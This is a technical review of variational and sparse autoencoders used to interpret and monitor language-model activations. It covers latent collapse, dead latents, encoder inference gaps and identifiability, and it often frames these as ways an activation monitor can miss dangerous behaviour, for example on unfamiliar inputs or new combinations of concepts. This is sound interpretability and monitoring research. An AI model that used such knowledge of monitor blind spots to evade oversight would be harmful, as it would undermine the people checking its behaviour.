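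The same arithmetic holds for any conditional model, meaning one whose decoder receives side information. For example, a decoder that reconstructs activations might receive the previous token's activation as well as the latents. Information that stays the same from token to token would then be the easiest to predict from that earlier activation, so a plan that persisted through the studied model's whole reply would be among the first things to disappear from the latents.

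Some researchers replaced the LSTM with a weaker decoder, which forces information into the latent but makes the model worse at modeling text. Weakening the decoder also can't fully prevent collapse, because the linear decoder above is about as weak as decoders get and its latents collapse too.

Others left the decoder alone and weakened the KL term. The most common method, annealing, raises the term's weight from 0 to 1 during training. Until the weight reaches 1, the objective is not the ordinary bound, and Lucas and colleagues found that the latents typically collapsed again once normal training resumed. Another method, free bits, ignores the gradient of the KL term for any latent whose divergence is below a threshold, but Lucas and colleagues cite reports that it makes training less stable. Researchers can also choose the prior and the encoder's family of distributions so that the two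 can never be equal. This keeps the divergence above zero, but the latent may still carry no information, as the N(1, 1) example shows.

Junxian He and colleagues think that latents often stop carrying information because the encoder learns too slowly. They trained a model with one latent on artificial sequences and tracked 500 data points during training, comparing the mean of the true posterior with the encoder's mean. At the start, both means were zero for every point. Then the true means began to spread out, so the decoder was starting to use the latent, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. Training also favours a decoder whose posterior the encoder can easily match, and by the end the true means had returned to zero and the latent had collapsed.

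Their remedy is to train the encoder until it stops improving before each decoder update, and to return to ordinary training once the mutual information stops rising. In their experiments this usually happened within five epochs, or passes through the data. The extra encoder updates take more compute, but the resulting models had better held-out likelihoods than strong models without latents on two text datasets and one of handwritten characters. The objective was unchanged, so ordinary training must sometimes collapse even when a better solution exists. Better encoder training does not help, however, when a latent collapses under the exact posterior, as in the linear case. An engineer can distinguish the two situations by freezing the decoder and training only the encoder. If the divergence stays at zero, the decoder does not use the latent.

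A latent may also carry no information because the data do not determine it. If p(x | z) is the same for every value of a latent, Bayes' theorem makes its posterior equal to its prior, and no encoder can improve on that. The problem arises easily when one latent sits above another. Let z₂ have a standard normal prior, let z₁ = uz₂ + noise of variance 1 − u², and let only z₁ feed the decoder. Then z₁ has a standard normal distribution whatever u is, so p(x) is the same for every u and no amount of data can favour one value over another. Yet in the direction with variance 5 and noise variance 1, z₂ carries 0.52 nats about the data if u = 0.9 and none if u = 0. The ELBO favours u = 0 if the encoder has to treat the two latents as independent, because they are independent under the true posterior only at u = 0, where z₂ has collapsed.

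A designer can hold u constant or, more generally, restrict the decoder to functions that give different outputs for different latent values. This makes the model somewhat less flexible, and the latent can still carry almost no information if the outputs differ by much less than the noise.

Demisse explains collapse through the standard deviation s of the encoder's output for each latent. The KL term pushes s towards 1 with a force of 1/s − s. The reconstruction term pushes s back down, but this force also fades as s approaches 1, because a latent that is mostly noise is of little use to the decoder. If the reconstruction force is, say, 2(1 − s)², it is a third of the KL force at s = 0.5, about a tenth at 0.9 and about a hundredth at 0.99. Past some point the latent does not recover. Demisse calls this gradient imbalance and adds a second cause, which is that sampling noise destroys information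 on its way to the decoder. The more information is destroyed, the less the model loses if the latent collapses.

In theory, a latent is at risk of collapsing when the ratio of the two forces falls below 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a threshold of about 0.006 separated active latents from collapsed ones with 99.8% accuracy. The ratio is therefore a good diagnostic, but the theory is far from predicting the right threshold.

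The remedy is a small change to the sampling step: the program draws z = m + s^λ ε, with λ at least 1, but still computes the KL term from s. With s = 0.5 and λ = 2, the decoder receives noise of standard deviation 0.25, while the KL term is computed as if it were 0.5. The number of collapsed latents fell from 16 to 1 on black-and-white digits and from 13 to 0 on handwritten characters.

With the discount, the KL term no longer belongs to the distribution that supplies the samples, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on ln p(x). In the previous section's worked example, λ = 2 lifts the best attainable value to −2.14, above the log-likelihood of −2.27. A monitor could therefore not use the objective as a conservative estimate of the log-likelihood. Demisse also notes a trade-off between reconstruction and the quality of newly generated samples. The method also suits inspection poorly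 because it pushes all the latents towards the same variance and spreads information across them, which is the opposite of what researchers use sparse autoencoders to do.

### Variational models of language-model activations

A dictionary for language-model activations needs different latents to be active on different inputs, and an ordinary variational autoencoder is bad at this. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*. When a latent isn't needed for an input, a sparse autoencoder sets it to zero, but a variational autoencoder's encoder outputs the prior, so the decoder receives random noise. The decoder can keep that noise out of the reconstruction only by giving the latent a weight of zero, which removes its effect on every other input too. A latent that is useful for only a few inputs is therefore likely to be lost altogether.

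They show this on artificial data from three separate four-dimensional subspaces. Four latents are enough for any one point, but the ordinary variational autoencoder used 13 for points in each subspace, roughly the number needed for all three together. Their hybrid, VAEase, multiplies each sampled latent by 1 − s before decoding, so an unused latent, with s near 1, reaches the decoder as almost exactly zero, while one in use, with s near 0, passes through nearly unchanged. VAEase used five, four and four latents on the three subspaces.

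On about two million activations from a Pythia model, VAEase used 22.5 active latents on average and had a reconstruction error of 39.5. A TopK sparse autoencoder with 30 active latents had an error of 45.1, and the ordinary variational autoencoder used 88 latents and had an error of 48.0. This shows that a stochastic encoder can give a more compact code for activations. Lu and colleagues did not look at what the latents represent, which they call well outside the scope of their work, so it remains open whether people can read the code.

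Baker and Li's hybrid on Pythia-70M removed spurious concepts better but left far more latents dead. In a 2026 rewrite of their paper, they tested the parts of the hybrid separately, and the results do not support the plausible explanation that the KL term caused the damage. According to this explanation, TopK selection passes reconstruction gradients only to the selected latents, while the KL term acts on all of them. A latent that isn't selected would then only be pulled towards zero, which would make it less likely to be selected next time.

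The public version of the hybrid does not sample. It fixes the variance at 1, which reduces the KL term to half the sum of the squared latents, an ordinary penalty on large values. Adding the same penalty to a plain TopK autoencoder with 2,048 latents, 256 of them active on each token of a one-layer language model, made the use of latents more even. The share of latents active less than a tenth as often as they would be under equal use fell from 75% to almost zero. This is probably because the penalty is smaller when latents share a component. For a component of size c, the sum of squares is c² if one latent carries it but only c²/2 if two latents with the same direction carry half each. The penalty also lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.900 to 0.846.

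The dead latents on Pythia-70M may have a simpler explanation. In the pair of autoencoders that Baker and Li re-examined, only 1,474 of the hybrid's 8,192 latents were live, but the hybrid was trained without the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, while its baseline was trained with it. The hybrid's advantage is also doubtful. When Baker and Li cut the baseline down to its 1,474 most used latents and ran two standard tests, the hybrid was better at removing a spurious correlation (0.10 against 0.02) but worse at changing one concept's latents without affecting other concepts (0.11 against 0.19). They cite an audit that recommends against using either test, partly because the spurious correlation test ranks a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

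When Baker and Li turned on sampling and let the model learn its variance, reconstruction became much worse. FVE dropped to 0.33 at a KL weight of 0.0001 and to zero at 0.01, where the output is no better than the mean activation. Removing the KL term raised FVE only to 0.35. The main cause was the noise, which is added before the TopK selection. In a trained autoencoder without noise, the value of the last latent selected was typically 0.0001 higher than that of the next one, while the smallest noise the hybrid allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05. In one trained hybrid, the encoder's mean was exactly zero for 24% of the chosen latents, and two passes over the same token chose sets of latents that overlapped little more than random sets would.

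Replacing TopK with a learned threshold made the selection steadier, but the noise then shifted the number of active latents away from its target of 256, to 122 in the worst case. All these experiments used one small language model, one layer and one dictionary size. They show that the KL term doesn't necessarily produce dead latents and that noise before a hard selection can do severe damage. They don't establish that variational sparse autoencoders work badly in general, especially since VAEase, which has a different design, did well.

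In *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomize which latents are selected. Each latent has a gate that opens with some probability, and a smooth approximation lets gradients pass through the random choice, so latents that would otherwise be dead receive some training signal. On GPT-2 and Qwen3, they report more live latents than their baselines and a better trade-off when few latents are active. The size of a latent also more closely tracked the confidence that its feature is present, which would be useful for setting an alarm threshold. Baker and Li also suggest moving the noise into the selection, but had not tested such a design. Nobody has yet compared the probabilistic TopK autoencoder with VAEase on the same activations.

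### Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

Ordinary sparse autoencoders also lose latents, even though they have no KL term and no sampling. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, and reports that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. It also cites an autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

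Dead and collapsed latents look alike to a monitor because neither responds to the input, but they arise differently in training. Collapse can be the best solution for the objective, as in the linear case, so further training in the same setting would not reverse it. A dead latent in a TopK autoencoder is usually wasted capacity. Its inactivity doesn't reduce any penalty in the loss, and reconstruction would improve if it learned a useful direction, but it doesn't learn one because a latent that is never active receives no gradient. In sparse autoencoders, the closest parallel to collapse is the L1 penalty's removal of small signals, which happens even at the optimum.

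Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many dead latents were already dead before training started. With the same settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2 and 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The difference came from the average activation. Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose starting encoder weight on the large entry is 0.01 receives +10 from it on every input and is always active. If that weight is −0.01, the latent receives −10, and the other entries cannot raise it above zero.

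They measure the problem by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For random starting weights and 100,000 test inputs, the predicted share of latents that can never rise above zero is

Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about one in 100,000 at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches one half. TopK selection is harsher, because the latents best aligned with the mean win the competition on every input. With 8,192 latents and 64 active, their second formula puts the share of dead latents at 98% for γ = 15. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its latents were dead at the start. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that died by losing this competition.

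Training revives some dead latents. Those that were inactive only because other latents had larger values recover fairly quickly as those values shrink. Those stuck below zero recover only after the autoencoder's bias, a constant subtracted from every activation, comes to match the mean activation. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

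The most common countermeasure is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* combined this loss with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in its largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applied the loss to an autoencoder of text embeddings with 9,216 latents, and the number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38, though results varied widely across its three training runs. But the auxiliary loss also ignores negative values, so it sends no gradient to a latent stuck below zero. Simon and colleagues found that it left at least 75% of latents dead in their worst cases.

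Simon and colleagues subtract the average activation before training, which adds almost no computation. This cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3. An ESM3 dictionary of 2,048 latents then captured 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary four times the size. Centring didn't solve the problem on the genomic model Evo1, where four of 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance and most latents can't rank high enough to activate, whatever the mean is. Rescaling all directions to equal variance did, but it also gives errors in negligible directions as much weight as errors in major ones. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried.

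The number of latents counted as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. A latent that fires on average once in 50 million tokens has an 82% chance of not firing in any given 10 million, so a check of that length would usually count it as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that many of its apparently dead latents did fire occasionally, and took this as a sign of poor training. A working detector of a very rare feature might equally fire this way.

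Counting live latents has the opposite weakness, because the count includes latents that are hardly ever used. In Baker and Li's plain TopK autoencoder, 99.3% of latents were active at least once in a million tokens, including most of the 75% that were hardly ever used. Among the nine versions without sampling that they compared, those with better reconstruction tended to have more of these nearly dead latents. Even use of latents is therefore a questionable goal, and it is the wrong one for a monitor, because a latent that detects a rare danger should almost never be active on ordinary traffic. The only direct way to find out whether such a latent still works is to run the studied model on examples of the danger.

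## How much does a fast encoder get wrong?

Even a latent that works can have the wrong value on a particular input. The encoder estimates it in a single pass, and training only makes these estimates good on average over the training data. The error lowers the bound, which falls short of ln p(x) by the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the true posterior. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split this shortfall into two parts. Write q for the encoder's output and q* for the best distribution in the allowed family for that one input. Then

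ln p(x) − ELBO(q) = [ln p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)].

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which arises when the allowed family of distributions is too simple to contain the true posterior. The second is the amortisation gap, which arises when the encoder does not find the best member of that family.

A model with two latents shows the approximation gap in isolation. Each latent has a standard normal prior, and the observation is their sum plus noise of variance 1. The latents are negatively correlated under the true posterior, but an encoder that outputs a separate mean and variance for each latent cannot represent this correlation. The best such encoder outputs the correct means and a variance of ½ for each latent, which leaves a gap of ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.14 nats, at every observation.

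The earlier model with one latent and noise of variance 1 can also illustrate the amortisation gap. Its true posterior is N(x/2, ½). An encoder trained only on observations between −2 and 2 might learn to output the correct mean, x/2, in that range but level off at 1 for observations above 2. At an observed value of 6, the posterior mean is 3 and the encoder outputs 1, with the right variance. The log-likelihood is −10.27 and the bound is −14.27. The variational family contains the exact posterior, so the whole difference of 4 nats is amortisation gap. In this example the gap equals the squared distance between the two means, so it is 1 nat at an observation of 4 and 9 nats at 8.

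Because of this error, an alarm set to sound when the latent exceeds 2 stays silent at an observation of 6, when it should sound, and would stay silent even at 60. An alarm based on the bound sounds too easily, because the bound makes the activation look 4 nats less probable under the model than it is. The extra sensitivity might be welcome, but an engineer who investigates the alarm can't tell how much of the score comes from a strange activation and how much from a poor encoder.

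The gaps tend to be largest on unfamiliar inputs because training adjusts the encoder only where there are training data. Searching for the best posterior for one input does not depend on the encoder's training, since the search uses only the input, the prior and the decoder. The decoder also learned from the training data, however, so the best posterior under the model may still describe the input badly. Some encoders do work on unfamiliar inputs. For example, one that had learned the exact rule x/2 would be right at both 6 and 60. But a monitor is meant to handle inputs that its builders did not anticipate, and average performance on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of performance on those.

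### What Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured

To find q*, Cremer and colleagues ignored the encoder and adjusted a mean and a variance for each image separately until the bound stopped improving. They estimated ln p(x) with two slower sampling methods and took the higher estimate. For models with 50 latents and an independent normal distribution for each, the gaps in nats were:

| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
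|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Even on images it had trained on, the encoder accounted for about half of the shortfall for digits and nearly three-quarters for photographs. Widening its layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortisation gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on clothing and from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on digits. On photographs, allowing a more flexible family of distributions almost removed the approximation gap, reducing it to 1.60 nats, but the amortisation gap rose to 42.12 nats.

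A flexible family can also reduce the amortisation gap, because its extra parameters help with encoding. Cremer and colleagues fixed a decoder for digits and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The amortisation gap was 43.22 nats with independent normal distributions and 12.86 with a flexible family. The approximation gap fell far less, from 1.91 to 0.43, so most of the improvement came from better encoding. They suggest that gains earlier papers attributed to richer posteriors may have come from a smaller amortisation gap.

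A flexible decoder also helps keep the approximation gap small, since training favours simple posteriors and such a decoder can produce them more easily. On digits, the gap was 3.90 nats with no hidden layers in the decoder and 1.63 nats with four. The decoder has less effect on whether the encoder finds those posteriors.

On clothing images held out from training, the approximation gap was about the same as on the training images, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder did. A model with a larger encoder assigned held-out images about the same likelihood as one with a flexible family, but its bound was clearly lower. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that researchers should sometimes restrict the encoder, because an over-expressive one lets both encoder and decoder overfit. A larger encoder may therefore narrow the gap on familiar activations without helping on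 the unfamiliar ones that concern a monitor's operator. These experiments did not measure the gap on inputs unlike the training data, since the held-out images also showed ordinary clothing.

### Why one pass is not enough for a sparse code

A sparse autoencoder outputs a single code and has no family of distributions, so only the amortisation gap carries over, which is the loss from using the encoder's code instead of the best sparse code for the same dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero under three assumptions. First, every combination of at most K of the N sources can occur, where K is at least 2. Second, a linear map projects the sources into M dimensions, where M is less than N but at least K log(N/K), and roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes (the restricted isometry property). Third, the encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and then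 applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, to each entry of the result.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let codes be non-negative with at most two latents active. The vectors divide the plane into three sectors, and each point is a non-negative combination of the two vectors that border its sector, so every point has exactly one code.

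The encoder has to find that code with one linear read-out per latent. The first latent's read-out must equal 1 on d₁ and must not be positive on d₂ or d₃, where the latent is off. If the directions only occurred singly, a negative value would work, because the encoder would set it to zero. But d₁ + d₂ is also a valid activation, and the first latent should still be 1 there, so the read-out must be exactly 0 on d₂ and, by the same argument, on d₃. Its values on the three directions therefore sum to 1. But the directions sum to zero, so these values must too, which is a contradiction.

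The most natural encoder, which uses the directions themselves as read-outs, gives ½ and ½ for d₁ + d₂ instead of 1 and 1. TopK selection doesn't help in this example because it changes which latents stay on, while the linear read-out still sets their sizes.

The general proof uses the same idea. Exact recovery would require N read-outs, each equal to 1 on its own direction and 0 on all the others, so a table of their values would be the N by N identity matrix, which has rank N. But each activation has only M entries, so the table can have rank at most M, and exact recovery is impossible when N is greater than M.

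The failure counts as an amortisation gap only if a slower method could find the right code, which requires the code to be unique. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, codes with at most K active latents are unique only if every set of 2K dictionary directions is linearly independent, which requires M to be at least 2K. This is because if two different codes of this kind produce the same activation, their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries and the dictionary maps it to zero.

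O'Neill and colleagues illustrate their theorem with three sources, two dimensions and up to two active latents. This example satisfies the inequality, since 2 ln(3/2) is 0.81, but 2K is 4 and M is only 2. If latents can be negative, any two non-parallel directions reach every point in the plane, so a typical point has three codes, one for each pair. In the 120-degree arrangement, for example, d₁ + d₂ is the same point as −d₃. Requiring non-negative latents makes the code unique in this arrangement because the directions surround the origin. If all three pointed into the same half of the plane, the middle one would be a mixture of the outer two, and no method could recover the code. This does not affect the theorem's rank argument, but the illustration does not by itself specify a solvable problem. The main synthetic experiment, with 8 dimensions and 3 active latents, is solvable provided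 that no six of its directions are linearly dependent.

Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result for latents that are either on or off, with noise in the activation. If a latent's direction is neither parallel nor at right angles to another's, no function of a single linear read-out gives the exact probability that the latent is on for every activation. They compare this to wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain is more likely and the sprinkler therefore less likely, even though the roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler. An encoder that assesses the evidence for each latent separately cannot make this correction in general. Directions at right angles need no correction, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) confirms that an ordinary sparse autoencoder then recovers the optimal code. But a dictionary with more directions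 than dimensions cannot have all of them at right angles.

The theorem is compatible with earlier proofs by Rangamani and colleagues in 2018 and Nguyen and colleagues in 2019 that shallow autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues say those proofs assume an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary and codes drawn at random, and guarantee only approximate success or success with high probability, while their own theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed code. The theorem shows that the gap cannot be zero, but experiments are needed to find out how large it is and how often it matters.

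### How large the gap is in experiments

O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 sources, with 3 active at a time, and observed them through 8 measurements. They scored each method by pairing every learned latent with a true source and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. They then gave the methods different amounts of help.

When encoders were trained on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the usual one-layer encoder. With 1,000 sources, 200 measurements and 20 active, the advantage was slightly larger. When the methods were given the true dictionary but not the codes, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder. Optimising each code separately, starting from the encoder's output, did best.

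When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, full sparse coding, which optimises every code during training as well as at inference, recovered the codes over 10% better than the other methods. Optimising the codes on a dictionary that a sparse autoencoder had already learned gave little or no improvement. Some of that dictionary's directions were presumably wrong, and optimising the codes cannot correct them.

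The sources' values were normally distributed, so half of the active ones were negative. An encoder that sets negative values to zero cannot output these, and some of the error may come from this mismatch rather than amortisation. On the other hand, O'Neill and colleagues used a basic version of sparse coding, and a standard algorithm for the same problem did significantly better.

They also trained three methods, each with 16,896 latents, on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small from 406 million tokens. The reconstruction error is relative to the size of the activations, and the last column is explained below.

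| Method | Reconstruction error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| 100 optimisation steps per batch | 0.070 | 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer improved reconstruction while using fewer latents. The third method is harder to judge because its lower number of active latents comes from ignoring values below 0.00001, and because O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised it for this scale.

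For the description score, GPT-4o explained each of 500 randomly chosen latents, using the ten tokens that activated the latent most and the output words it made more likely. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. A score of 1 means perfect predictions. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that readable latents do not need a simple encoder.

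The result is encouraging but narrow. The experiment tested descriptions against strong activations, where latents are usually easiest to describe, and its baseline was an early type of sparse autoencoder, not a TopK one. O'Neill and colleagues also discuss an older worry, which they attribute to Bricken and colleagues, that a powerful encoder could compute features the studied model doesn't use. They call a ban on such encoders overly restrictive, because the studied model itself computes its activations through many layers. But a description score can't settle this, because the encoder might detect that a word introduces a purpose clause even if no later layer of the studied model does.

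### What better inference takes

The table shows the estimated compute needed for the GPT-2 dictionary above, based on formulas from O'Neill and colleagues. The entry for matching pursuit is a simple count of the compute needed to compare the activation with the whole dictionary 30 times.

| Method | Operations per activation | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 52 million | 1 |
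| Encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units | 324 million | 6 |
| Sparse autoencoder plus 5 refinement steps | 325 million | 6 |
| Matching pursuit, 30 steps | 779 million | 15 |
| Sparse autoencoder plus 100 refinement steps | 5,274 million | 102 |

GPT-2 Small needs roughly 250 million operations per token, so 100 refinement steps on a single layer would take about 20 times as much compute as running the model. That is practical in an audit but probably not on live traffic.

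Matching pursuit is an old algorithm that builds the code one latent at a time. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds an autoencoder around this algorithm and contrasts it with TopK. TopK picks all its latents at once, so it can pick several that explain the same part of the activation. On the point d₁ + d₂ in the plane, matching pursuit with non-negative latents first sets one latent to 0.5, then sets the other to 0.75, then raises the first to 0.875. Each further step halves the remaining error, so the code approaches the correct values of 1 and 1.

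An auditor can also change the number of steps after training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that further steps are guaranteed to keep improving the reconstruction, which isn't true of other sparse autoencoders. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses no learned encoder. Its dictionary consists of stored activations from the language model, and matching pursuit describes each new activation as a combination of them.

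Refinement uses the encoder's output as a starting point and then improves it. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) also describes this approach for variational models. In the Gaussian example, the gradient of the bound with respect to the encoder's mean m is 6 − 2m. If the mean starts at the encoder's output of 1 and the step size is 0.25, three steps move it to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, and the gap falls from 4 nats to 1, 0.25 and 0.06. If it starts at the prior mean of 0 instead, one step reaches 1.5, which is already better than the encoder's output, so the encoder saves less than one step on inputs this unfamiliar.

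As a compromise, a monitor could run the encoder on all traffic and refine the code only in suspicious cases. It should pick those cases by reconstruction error rather than by the latent of interest, because the encoder may have set that latent too low. A poor code often leaves a large reconstruction error. For the observation of 6, the squared error is 25 with the encoder's mean and 9 with the correct mean.

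### Tests on larger models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether better inference helps when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. In their synthetic data, concept 1 might appear with concept 2 in training, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. An encoder can then learn to detect concept 1 partly from concept 2, and that shortcut fails in the test. Dangerous behaviour might well appear to a monitor as a new combination of individually ordinary concepts.

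With the true dictionary, optimising each code separately classified the new combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 possible concepts, so the problem is solvable. But when Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and replaced only the encoder with the same optimisation, recovery hardly improved, whether the search started from zero or from the encoder's code. Many of the dictionary's directions were far from the true ones. They conclude that the bottleneck is learning the dictionary rather than inference.

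The encoder's errors are hard to separate from the dictionary's, however, because training uses the encoder's codes to update the dictionary. If the encoder confuses overlapping concepts for a billion tokens, the dictionary may learn to confuse them too, and a better search for codes after training would then not fix it. Optimising the codes during training avoided this on small problems. With 100 concepts and 1,000 samples, it raised recovery to about 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sparse autoencoders did not close the gap even with more data. But with 10,000 concepts, optimising the codes gave a recovery of only about 0.3.

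Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the same method on real activations by training classifiers on the codes for eight text datasets. They used 16,384 latents and activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. Average accuracy was 95.8% for separately optimised codes, 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. None of these datasets withholds known combinations of concepts, so the comparison doesn't test the case where the encoder should do worst.

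Vafaii and colleagues report larger gains on the same layer of the same model. Their method, BeFOND, refines its estimates of all the latents together over ten steps instead of using an encoder. During these steps, latents with overlapping directions suppress one another. With 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, BeFOND's single best latent detected a concept with 78.9% accuracy on average. The best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same number of tokens reached 77.4%, as did a public one trained on 8 billion.

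The difference was larger in a test that changes one attribute through its latents and checks that the other attributes stay the same. BeFOND scored 0.827, the public autoencoder 0.756, and the best one-pass method with equal training 0.748. When the classifier could use five latents instead of one, the methods' scores were closer, so part of the benefit is that BeFOND concentrates a concept in one latent, which helps someone who has to read the latents.

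Iterative inference alone did not produce these gains. Vafaii and colleagues also ran an older iterative method that used 20 steps and learned its dictionary in a conventional way. It scored 75.1% and 0.685, below the one-pass autoencoders on both tests. They say earlier attempts at iterative inference on language models had mixed results. Their own method differs in both how it learns the dictionary and how it infers the codes.

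An encoder that reconstructs activations more accurately can also give less consistent results across training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave a sparse autoencoder an encoder with several refinement steps. On synthetic data, repeated training runs then produced nearly the same latents. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same change gave the lowest reconstruction error of any model in the paper, but the codes and the dictionary varied more from run to run. The paper attributes the added variation to difficulties in training, not to a limit of the encoder.

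## Do the recovered latents correspond to anything in the network?

When two training runs on the same activations give different latents, it is unclear which latents, if any, describe the network being studied. A better encoder or more data won't always settle this, because two quite different sets of latents can explain the activations equally well. A latent variable model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine the latents, except for harmless changes such as reordering.

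The standard counterexample is the earlier one of formality and topic, whose scaled sum and difference fit the data equally well. Call the two latents z₁ and z₂, each with a standard normal prior, and let the decoder be x₁ = 2z₁ + noise, x₂ = z₂ + noise. Taking the scaled sum and difference rotates the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new latents are also independent. With the decoder x₁ = √2(u₁ + u₂) + noise, x₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 + noise, no amount of data can distinguish the new version from the original.

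The choice of rotation still affects alarms set on individual latents. If formality and topic are both 1.5, the rotated latents are 2.1 and 0. An alarm that triggers when the first latent exceeds 2 would then go off in the rotated model but not in the original. Alarms based on likelihood or reconstruction error behave identically in both models.

Training on the ELBO can break the tie, but only in favour of latents that line up with the directions of greatest variance, which may not be the real causes. If the noise variance is 1 and the encoder has to treat the latents as independent, the original model's bound is 0.10 nats higher because the latents are also uncorrelated in its true posterior. Training would still choose z₁ and z₂ if the real causes were u₁ and u₂.

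*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the same problem arises for any prior with two or more independent continuous latents, whether or not they are normally distributed. There are infinitely many ways to mix the latents so that each new one depends on all the old ones and the prior stays the same. One way is to reshape each latent into a normal distribution, rotate, and then undo the reshaping. A flexible decoder can compensate for the mixing, so p(x) doesn't change either. Disentanglement, the goal of having one latent for each factor that varies in the data, is therefore impossible without labels unless the researcher makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

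Locatello and colleagues then tested how well the usual assumptions work. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image sets with known factors, using six objectives designed for disentanglement, six strengths of each and 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the random starting weights). The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. They found no reliable way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels, since neither reconstruction error nor the ELBO tracked the scores consistently. Settings chosen with labels on one image set matched or beat a random choice on another only 59% of the time, even with the same scoring method. These were small models of simple images, but researchers studying an LLM also have no list of true features to check against.

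### Assumptions that make the latents unique

Side information can rule out the rotation. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019), the prior depends on an additional observed variable, such as a class label or the time. Suppose that formality has variance 4 and topic variance 1 in legal documents, and the reverse in chat messages. Within the legal documents, the rotated latents have a covariance of 1.5, so they are not independent and the rotated model doesn't fit. If only the averages differed between the two kinds of text, the rotated latents would remain independent within each, and the side information would not rule out the rotation. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove this exception.

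Their theorem allows a nonlinear decoder, as long as different latent values always give different outputs. If the mean and variance of each of n latents change with the side variable, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 sufficiently varied values of that variable. The latents are then unique up to reordering and a separate rescaling or nonlinear transformation of each one. On artificial data with five latents, the latents their model recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants failed to recover them. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, had already proved uniqueness for a method trained to distinguish real pairings of data and side information from shuffled ones.

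The theorem requires every latent's distribution to change with side information about the text, such as its language, its source or a token's position. Such information is easy to find, but the guarantee would not cover a latent for deception whose distribution was the same in every language and source.

With a linear decoder, the latents can be unique without side information if they are independent and not normally distributed. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. After the 45-degree rotation, exactly one of u₁ and u₂ is always zero, so the two are uncorrelated but not independent. Mixtures of independent latents usually look more normal than the latents themselves, so independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the directions along which the data look least normal.

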